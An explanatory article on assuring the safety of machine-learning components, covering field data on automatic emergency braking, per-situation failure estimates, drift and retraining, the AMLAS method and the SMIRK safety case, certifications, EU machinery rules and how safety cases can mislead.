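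Two identical copies of a model that perform the same operations in the same order must give identical results, so any difference reveals a hardware fault. Different models often disagree slightly even when both computers work correctly, so their voter has to tolerate small differences, and a small hardware error can go unnoticed. A system that relies on different models therefore still needs hardware protection in each channel.

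## Evidence from service and after software changes

Tests, proofs and redundancy calculations predict how a safety function will behave in use. Once a product is on the market, engineers can compare these predictions with what happens. The largest body of such data concerns automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. Current systems largely rely on a trained camera model to recognise vehicles and pedestrians, often combined with radar.

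### Emergency braking on the road

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator NHTSA. The non-profit MITRE analyses the partnership's data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) combined nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. 7.7 million vehicles appeared in both sets of records.

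PARTS didn't know how far each vehicle had driven, so it used quasi-induced exposure. It divided the number of times vehicles hit the one ahead by the number of times similar vehicles were hit from behind, which emergency braking should not affect. For example, if there are 1,000 front hits for every 1,000 rear hits among vehicles without the system, and 510 for every 1,000 among vehicles with it, the reduction is 49 percent. PARTS also used a regression to adjust for the driver's age, the weather, the light and other factors.

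The study found a reduction of 49 percent. The reduction rose from 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) then divided the crashes by severity.

| Crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Into the vehicle ahead, any severity | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
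| Into the vehicle ahead, moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Into the vehicle ahead, serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Into a pedestrian or cyclist, possible injury or worse | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
| Into a pedestrian or cyclist, serious injury or death | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found a larger effect for pedestrians, with 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes for vehicles with pedestrian braking (*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, 2022). *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared crash rates per insured vehicle year and also used quasi-induced exposure. The results may differ partly because PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs.

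IIHS found no difference between vehicles with and without the system at night on roads without streetlights. In daylight or under street lighting, the reduction was 32 to 33 percent, according to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which asked NHTSA to require systems that work in all light conditions. More than a third of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark on unlit roads. Streetsblog USA (2022) reported that the benefit also disappeared on roads with speed limits above 50 mph (80 km/h).

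PARTS found that braking for other vehicles was less effective in the dark, but it found no significant effect of lighting on braking for pedestrians. This is only weak evidence against the IIHS result, because PARTS analyzed far fewer pedestrian crashes and cautions that its sample may have been too small to reveal such differences.

A later study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which vehicles with the system still crash unexpectedly often. These vehicles were over-represented in crashes into the vehicle ahead on ice, snow and curves, and among older drivers. Poor grip could explain the results on ice just as well as poor detection. PARTS doesn't treat the figures as a measure of effectiveness, and they are more useful for deciding what to test next.

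### Braking without cause

A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. CarExpert mentions reports of this "phantom braking" in some models. In autumn 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in the United States because a software update could cause false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking.

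Quasi-induced exposure could hide the harm from false braking. If false braking leads to more collisions from behind, it adds control crashes, which makes the system look more effective than it is. A check against mileage suggests that this error is small across the fleet. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, a study using vehicle mileage found a 50 percent reduction, compared with 48 percent from the crash-based method. Frequent false braking would have made the crash-based figure higher. The fleet average could still hide a fault in one vehicle model.

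### Benefit and integrity level

These studies show that emergency braking prevents many crashes, but not that it meets a given SIL. Showing that would require knowing how often the function had to act and how often it failed, and police reports don't record the cases where the system braked in time. PARTS also didn't know whether the system was switched on, or whether it used a camera alone or with radar.

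If every crash that would have happened without the system counts as a demand, the system failed on 51 percent of demands, while even SIL 1 allows at most 10 percent. This isn't the true failure rate, because some drivers had probably switched the system off and, in some crashes, the brakes could not have stopped the car in time. Preventing half of these crashes is a large benefit in a car with an attentive driver, but a driverless forklift with the same record would need another safety function.

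### Updating a failure estimate

Engineers who can count successes and failures directly can update an estimate with each new demand. A common method starts with an initial guess a for the probability of success and a weight W, which is the number of observations the guess is worth. After r successes and s failures, the estimate is

(r + aW) / (r + s + W)

With an initial guess of 0.5 and a weight of 2, five successes and 17 failures give an estimated success rate of 6/24, or 25 percent. The guess accounts for W/(r + s + W) of the total weight, where W is the weight of the guess and r and s are the numbers of successes and failures. In this example, that share is 2/24, or 8.3 percent.

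A single estimate for all conditions can hide a serious weakness. *CUBICS*, a method published in August 2026 by researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, therefore keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. It needs a list of situations, a belief about how often each occurs, and a record of the model's successes and failures. The record could come from shadow mode, in which the model runs in a real machine without controlling it.

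If the machine cannot determine which situation it is in, it divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the probability is 80 percent for rain and 20 percent for dry weather, one failure to detect a person adds 0.8 failures to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. An overall estimate then weights each situation by how often it occurs.

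In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 observations, the estimates approached the true failure rates. The researchers then applied the method to an object detector and 10,000 labelled driving images. The table shows the results for detecting people.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Share resting on the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
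| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

Combining the situations gave the same overall rate as pooling all the images, 65.3 percent, but with 21 times as much uncertainty. Pooling hides how little data there is for rare situations and how uncertain it is how often they occur.

The researchers recommend improving the model where its detection rate is low and the uncertainty is small, and testing more where the rate looks adequate but the uncertainty is large. For fog, they suggest more data or restricted use. Restricting use seems the better choice because the 22 observations already point to a real weakness. If the observations were independent, a detector with a true detection rate of 65 percent would find five or fewer of the 22 people less than once in 10,000 such tests.

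Mistakes about the situation can produce overconfident estimates, though the researchers conclude that they don't and that their main effect is to blur the differences between situations. If the system wrongly files 1 percent of the clear daytime observations under fog, then by the formula above, the estimate for fog doubles to 51 percent and the share resting on the guess falls to 3 percent, so the estimate looks both better and more certain than it should.

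The method also assumes that the failure rate within each situation is constant, so it gives an observation from five years ago the same weight as a new one. It counts missing a distant, half-hidden person the same as missing one directly ahead. The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions, and ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations. Finally, the test used labelled images, whereas in service somebody has to find out whom the model missed, for example by comparing its output with a second sensor.

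### Indicators and triggers

A safety performance indicator is a measurement linked to a safety claim, with a threshold that triggers a response. Counting the model's misses is the most direct indicator, but it is slow because misses are rare. If the model misses one person in 200,000 demands, which is its limit, and each forklift has two demands an hour, a single forklift would miss one person in about 11 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 100 would miss one about every six weeks.

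Engineers therefore also need indicators that change before anyone is hurt. The forklift in the earlier example missed 10⁻⁶ of demands in clear air and 10⁻⁴ in dust. On these figures it exceeds its limit once more than about 4 percent of demands occur in dusty air. A possible set of indicators would be:

| Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demands in dusty air | Above 4% | Reduce speed and reassess the miss rate |
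| Person detected by the lidar but not by the model | Any case | Investigate and add similar cases to the tests |
| Monitor alarms per hour | Twice the rate in trials | Inspect the camera and its surroundings |
| Contact with a person | Any case | Take the forklift out of service |

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint from the company Wybe Labs, proposes a similar scale of responses for robots. After a collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from the operating domain, the robot immediately enters a safe state. A severe loss of one ability, such as recognising people, leads to narrower permissions and a new evaluation. If several subsystems deteriorate together, the robot's authorisation is reduced in stages and may end. Smaller deviations lead only to closer monitoring or more human supervision.

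A bad reading restricts the robot permanently only if a second reading or a check of the sensor confirms it. Otherwise, occasional sensor faults would eventually remove all the robot's permissions. Eide and Holt also point out that stopping isn't always safe, for example when a robot is halfway through lifting a patient. The robot should then finish moving to a safe position before it stops.

### Changes in the environment

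A model's surroundings can change even if the model stays the same. TR 5469 distinguishes two forms of this change, data drift and concept drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because of the seasons, new lighting or a replacement sensor with a different voltage. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if a factory runs a machine faster, a distance between the machine and a worker that used to be safe may no longer be.

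Data drift can make a detector miss more people even when the model stays the same. In the CUBICS measurements, the detector missed 35 percent of people in clear daylight and 42 percent in rain at night. A fleet that moved from clear days to rainy nights would therefore miss a fifth more people.

Some drift detectors track the model's errors. The early drift detection method, which TR 5469 mentions, raises an alarm when the intervals between errors become shorter. This requires knowing when the model was wrong. Other detectors compare recent inputs with the original data. Eide and Holt mention the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move, on average, to match another. If every image becomes 10 brightness units darker, the distance between the old and new distributions of average brightness is 10. Such a comparison needs no labels, but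 it can't detect concept drift when the inputs look the same.

For the forklift, monitoring the environment reveals a change much faster than counting misses. If the share of demands that occur in dust rises from 1 to 10 percent, 100 demands will include about ten in dust instead of one, and the operator can notice this within about two days. Even then, a single forklift would have only one miss in 91,000 demands, or about one in five years.

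Eide and Holt propose that gradual drift should lead to recertification or a revised operating domain, without reducing the robot's permissions. That is too lenient for the dusty warehouse, where the forklift already exceeds its limit. The operator should reduce the forklift's speed or keep people out of its path during the review.

### After retraining

Engineers often respond to drift by retraining the model. As with the saw's hand detector, correcting one weakness can change the model's output for other inputs, because the same parameters contribute to many decisions. Suppose a tiny detector adds a person's apparent height to their contrast with the background and reports a person if the sum is at least 1.

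| Person | Height | Contrast | Old score: height + contrast | New score: 0.7 × height + 1.6 × contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent double | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.90, missed | 1.08, detected |
| Standing in dim light | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.10, detected | 0.95, missed |

Retraining corrected the first case but introduced an error in the second. In a network with millions of shared parameters, nobody can tell from the size of the change which inputs it affects. Some of the earlier evidence is still valid.

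| Evidence | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, limits and operating domain | Still valid |
| Proofs about the backup, switch or safety filter | Still valid if they don't depend on the model or its speed |
| Failure-free test demands | The count starts again |
| Proofs about the network | Engineers must run them again |
| Monitors that use the model's features or error rates | Engineers must recalibrate them |
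| Overlap of errors with a second channel | Engineers must measure it again |
| Service record of the old version | Supports a prior belief about the new one |

Regression tests repeat old tests on the new software version. Engineers should compare the results case by case, because a model that makes fewer errors overall may still fail where the old one succeeded. If the new version has no new failures in 10,000 independent cases, then by the usual bound for failure-free tests, new failures could still occur in up to 3 of 10,000 demands, which is 60 times the forklift's limit. Eide and Holt would make every confirmed failure a required test for recertification. Those tests should include new variations of the recorded cases, since a retrained model may have learned only the recorded ones.

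In a staged release, the new version first runs in shadow mode, alongside the old one but without controlling the machine. Reviewers need to examine only cases where the two versions disagree, though this won't reveal a person whom both fail to detect. The new version then takes control of a few machines, and later the rest, while the old version can still be restored. Tesla's faulty 2021 update reached only a limited group of drivers, which kept the recall small.

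Staged release reveals gross errors quickly but takes much longer to show that a safety function meets a strict limit on misses. Ten forklifts complete about 14,400 demands in a month. If none fails, the upper bound on the miss rate is one in 4,800 demands, still 42 times the limit. A fleet of 100 forklifts could complete the required 600,000 demands in shadow mode in 125 days, if an independent sensor detects every miss.

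Eide and Holt's wider proposal treats compliance as the distance between the system's present state and the region an assessor certified. They measure changes in the model, its abilities, its performance at work and its environment. Worse results can automatically reduce a robot's permissions, but better results lead only to human review, since an apparent improvement may mean the tasks have become easier. A suspended robot must go through shadow mode, a supervised trial and an audit before it regains its permissions.

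The proposal gives a useful order of steps, but nobody has tested it on real or simulated data. Eide and Holt supply no thresholds and don't fully define the distance. They also leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws permissions is itself a safety function that needs a SIL.

### Frozen and continuously learning models

All of this assumes that engineers can identify the version in use. A model frozen at release keeps the same parameters until somebody installs an update, so its tests and service record apply to the same model. A model that keeps learning in operation may change every day. If the forklift's model changed daily, each version would face about 48 demands, so a day without a failure would show only that its miss rate is below about 6 percent.

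For models that keep learning, Eide and Holt suggest measuring changes against limits that an assessor has approved in advance. Limits on the parameters alone would not be enough, because a small parameter change can affect the model's output for any input. A fixed safety filter outside the model could limit its actions, but engineers would then have to base the safety claim on the filter.

Since TR 5469 allows learning in operation only at usage level D, a model that can affect a safety function must stay frozen in service. The manufacturer can still collect data from machines in service, retrain the model centrally, and test and release each result as a new frozen version. TR 5469 advises planning for such updates from the earliest design stages, including how to tell when a machine can safely install one and how to detect a failed update.

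## Safety cases and the decisions of assessors

An assessor who has to approve a machine receives test results, proofs, calculations and perhaps a service record. None of these alone shows that the machine is safe, so a safety case connects them. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adopt a definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

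Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical forklift claims that the forklift misses at most one demand in 200,000 in a particular warehouse. This claim depends on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The forklift met the limit in tests | 600,000 demands without a failure | The judges may have overlooked a miss |
| The tests resembled the warehouse | Counts of postures, clothing and dusty hours | Different goods may bring more dust |
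| The forklift stays within the tested conditions | A dust sensor that lowers the speed | Dust may clog the sensor |
| The installed model is the tested one | Version records and a checksum | Someone may install an urgent update without testing it |

The argument explains why the four claims together are enough. If the second claim is false, for example, the 600,000 demands are not evidence about this warehouse. Engineers often draw the whole structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning steps, assumptions and evidence.

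### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It is mainly for models that engineers train on labelled examples before release. Engineers apply it alongside development and return to earlier stages when they find a problem in a later one.

| Stage | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the machine's safety requirements the learned component must meet |
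| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and have experts or simulations check them |
| 3. Data | Specify what the data must contain, then collect separate sets for development, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Learning | Train the model, record the design decisions and run the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Have people independent of the developers test the model or prove properties of it, with at least one check per requirement |
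| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system, record expected errors and monitor the assumptions |

Each stage ends with a ready-made argument pattern, which the engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the first two stages with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The component has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. The model must therefore meet requirements such as locating a person to within 5 pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. In the third stage, the data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, a model for predicting kidney failure had very high reported accuracy, but its training data were unbalanced because 93.6 percent of the patients were men.

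Hawkins and colleagues say the verification data must stay hidden from the developers. They also want results to be meaningful in the operating domain, and proofs about small pixel changes often are not.

AMLAS assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole machine have already set the right safety requirements, so it does not supply the tolerable failure rate. The 0.93 figure is only an example.

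### SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which they believe is the first complete and openly published safety case for a learned component in a driver assistance system. SMIRK brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. Its operating domain is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

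When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then exclude impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes fully.

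The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so it rejects the detection if the average squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004. The team first gave it the whole image, but the background hid the differences between people and other objects. They got the best results by cutting out the detected object and stretching it to a standard shape. The monitor remained unreliable at close range, so it works only on objects at least 10 metres away.

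The hazard analysis identified two dangers: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). The team considered a missed pedestrian more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas nobody in the car can counteract ghost braking. The requirements therefore allow up to 7 percent missed pedestrians within 50 metres but only 0.1 percent false detections per image within 80 metres. This trade-off relies on a driver, so it would be indefensible for a driverless forklift.

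The data came from 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with basic shapes such as cones and cubes. The team trained the model on only three of the figures: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes. They reserved a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification. Engineers from a different company ran the verification.

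| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the detector mistook too many shapes for pedestrians. The monitor rejected every shape, but it also rejected people, and the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Over all distances, 92 percent of the additional misses were of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. SMIRK missed him in 3.8 percent of his images and the businesswoman in 0.13 percent, probably because nobody in the training data was dressed like him.

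The internal tests did not reveal this, since the monitor raised the misses there only from 173 to 193, so it was worthwhile to keep some figures back for an independent team. The result still passed because the limit was so loose. Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent from the example in AMLAS and adapted other requirements from earlier research, rather than deriving the limit from a tolerable accident rate. Also, once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single mistake by the monitor can cancel braking for the rest of the approach.

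The requirement in the last row of the table allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of sequences. SMIRK's result was 2.3 percent, which fails the requirement as written, but Borg and colleagues compared it with a limit of 3 percent and therefore concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

In whole-system tests, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, and it never braked for a shape in 13 others. The team chose the 25 scenarios to cover every pair of conditions, such as a running pedestrian and a fast car, so they were not a random sample of approaches. The same result from a random sample would have put the rate of failures to brake below 11 percent.

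The car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 runs. In one, it slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards it from 20 metres away and it slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s, although full braking for half a second would normally cut its speed by about 4 m/s. Both runs counted as passes because the requirement was that SMIRK start to brake.

Borg and colleagues admit many gaps. Apart from the moving clouds, the simulated scenery hardly varies, so the model saw very few things that were not pedestrians. All the human figures have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a simpler one. SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. It detected only 84 percent of pedestrians whose figures touched the edge of the image, and 78 percent when the monitor was in use. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the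 record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues also state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Later methods

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a later extension of AMLAS to controllers that learn by trial and error. According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), researchers have applied this family of methods to systems including a component of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts the paths of other road users.

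Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, changes how engineers build the argument itself. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) restricts them to five kinds of step, because free-form arguments are hard to check. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain the five in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Applied to the forklift, they would be:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "The forklift is safe" becomes "it misses at most one demand in 200,000".
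- **Substitution** replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, such as a claim about the test forklift in place of one about the forklift on sale.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, as in the table of four claims.
- **Calculation** derives a number, such as the upper limit from 600,000 failure-free demands.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test report or another piece of evidence.

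Side claims justify the steps. The substitution, for example, is valid only if both forklifts have the same camera, brakes and software.

Engineers also record defeaters, specific reasons why a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence might be wrong. They must then refute each one, change the design or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, a useful defeater would have been that the monitor may reject people wearing clothes that do not appear in the training data. The verification results support this defeater, so the team would have had to retrain the monitor or justify the extra misses.

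Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, criticise both methods. They find AMLAS laborious and too focused on the period before release, and point out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to ensure that a case covers everything relevant. They propose a checklist for examining requirements, verification and service under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Such a list makes omissions less likely but can't show that the entries are true.

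### Two applications of the car standard

A car's safety case must also satisfy several standards. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) work out how an independent assessor could combine ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800. Their example is a learned model that estimates how full a car battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

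A conventional monitor checks the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the model's estimate. The assessor judges this monitor and the whole function under ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model, including questions such as whether its training data still represents the batteries as they age.

Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor can't catch every dangerous error, because an estimate may stay stuck at a plausible value or be wrong by a constant amount. The model therefore needs safety requirements of its own. To find out how the model responds to bad inputs, they inject faults by systematically distorting its sensor readings. The study describes a method of assessment and is not a certification.

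In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems apply the car standard in a factory because they find no complete method for machine learning in the machinery standards. Their model must stop a robot arm when a person comes near, but not when a driverless vehicle does. They define the operating domain with limits such as a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

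Kurzidem and colleagues consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the model at the start. They begin with an incomplete specification and repeat the cycle of collecting data, training, evaluating and correcting until the evidence is sufficient. This is realistic, but the team should set the tolerable accident rate before the first cycle. Otherwise the team could judge the evidence sufficient at whatever performance the model has reached.

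### What the certificates cover

In April 2025 Invanta announced that its NeuraSafe camera sensor had received a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. The sensor uses AI to detect people near machines such as presses and crushers, and can stop the machine. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind. If the certificate covers the learned detection, it goes further than IFA's decision on the saw, where IFA accepted the cameras only as an assistance system.

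The announcement does not settle that question. It gives no certification body, test conditions or miss rate, and does not specify whether SIL 1 refers to a function that rarely has to act or one in frequent use. The SIL figures apply to random hardware failures, so even the full certificate might not show how often the sensor fails to detect a person. A buyer should ask for the certificate and the assessor's report, and check which function, operating domain and software version they cover.

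On 27 August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, for the management processes at the development and research centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. The assessor accepted how the centre organises its work on AI, but did not approve any model or vehicle. TÜV Rheinland offers product certification as a separate service. A sound process makes a good product more likely, but a team can follow every step and still train a detector that misses construction workers.

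A planned standard for sensors that protect people, IEC 62998-1, could make product certificates more informative. According to the contents listed in iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026), the draft limits how often environmental influences may make a sensor lose its ability to detect, and sets minimum probabilities for correct decisions. Failing to detect a person in fog, for example, would count against a numerical limit. National committees voted on the draft until 1 May 2026, and the catalogue gives September 2027 as the publication date.

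### European rules for machinery and aircraft

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027. Its strictest category includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines that have such systems built in. Manufacturers can't approve these products themselves, even if they follow every harmonised standard. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU country, must examine the design, assess the manufacturer's full quality system or check each unit.

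The regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system not make the machine act outside its defined task and range of movement. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

People could disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learned during development but stays frozen in service, like the one in the saw, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask a notified body early. If the model keeps learning in service, outside examination alone won't be enough, because ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers no way to justify using such a model in a safety function.

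*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, as the first usable guidance for Level 1 applications, in which the AI only assists a person. In March 2024 EASA extended the guidance to Level 2, where people and AI work as a team, and in November 2025 it published a first proposal for detailed specifications. A system like Pai's, which warns pilots of a No Entry sign, would probably fit Level 1, but an autopilot that no person supervises is outside both levels.

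### Persuasive but wrong cases

The main criticism of safety cases is that they can convince readers of something untrue. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the work as documenting that belief.

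This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. The format of a safety case encourages it, because its writers start with the conclusion and then collect support for it. Chen and colleagues report that engineers sometimes draw the argument only afterwards, to justify decisions they have already made. SMIRK's 3 percent limit is a much milder example of how a case can mislead, since a reader who checked only the table of results would find every requirement met.

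In reply, Bloomfield and Rushby propose actively searching for defeaters. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), engineers should write counterclaims and even whole counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. This works best if the people who write the counter-case gain nothing from approval, but it still can't reveal a danger that nobody thinks of.

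Others have tried to measure how much confidence a case deserves. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one measure that counts doubts, called defeaters. A score of 9|10 means the engineers have identified ten defeaters and resolved nine. The score doesn't account for how serious the defeaters are, so a team could raise it to 99|100 by adding and resolving 90 trivial ones, even if the one still unresolved is fatal to the case.

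Probabilities have a different weakness, because splitting the same argument into more steps can lower the overall confidence. If a case has 20 independent steps and the assessor is 99 percent confident in each, confidence in the whole is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. If the engineers explain the same reasoning more carefully in 40 steps, also at 99 percent each, it falls to 67 percent, although the case is now easier to check. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reached rather negative conclusions about such quantitative methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to avoid these objections, because engineers must first show that the argument is logically sound. But they concede that the absolute values for higher-level claims mean little and are useful only for comparisons.

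Borg and colleagues released SMIRK's code, data and test reports, so outsiders can also check the system and find the mismatched limit and the missed images of the construction worker. Commercial manufacturers rarely publish this much, so their customers depend on how thoroughly the assessor looked for such problems.
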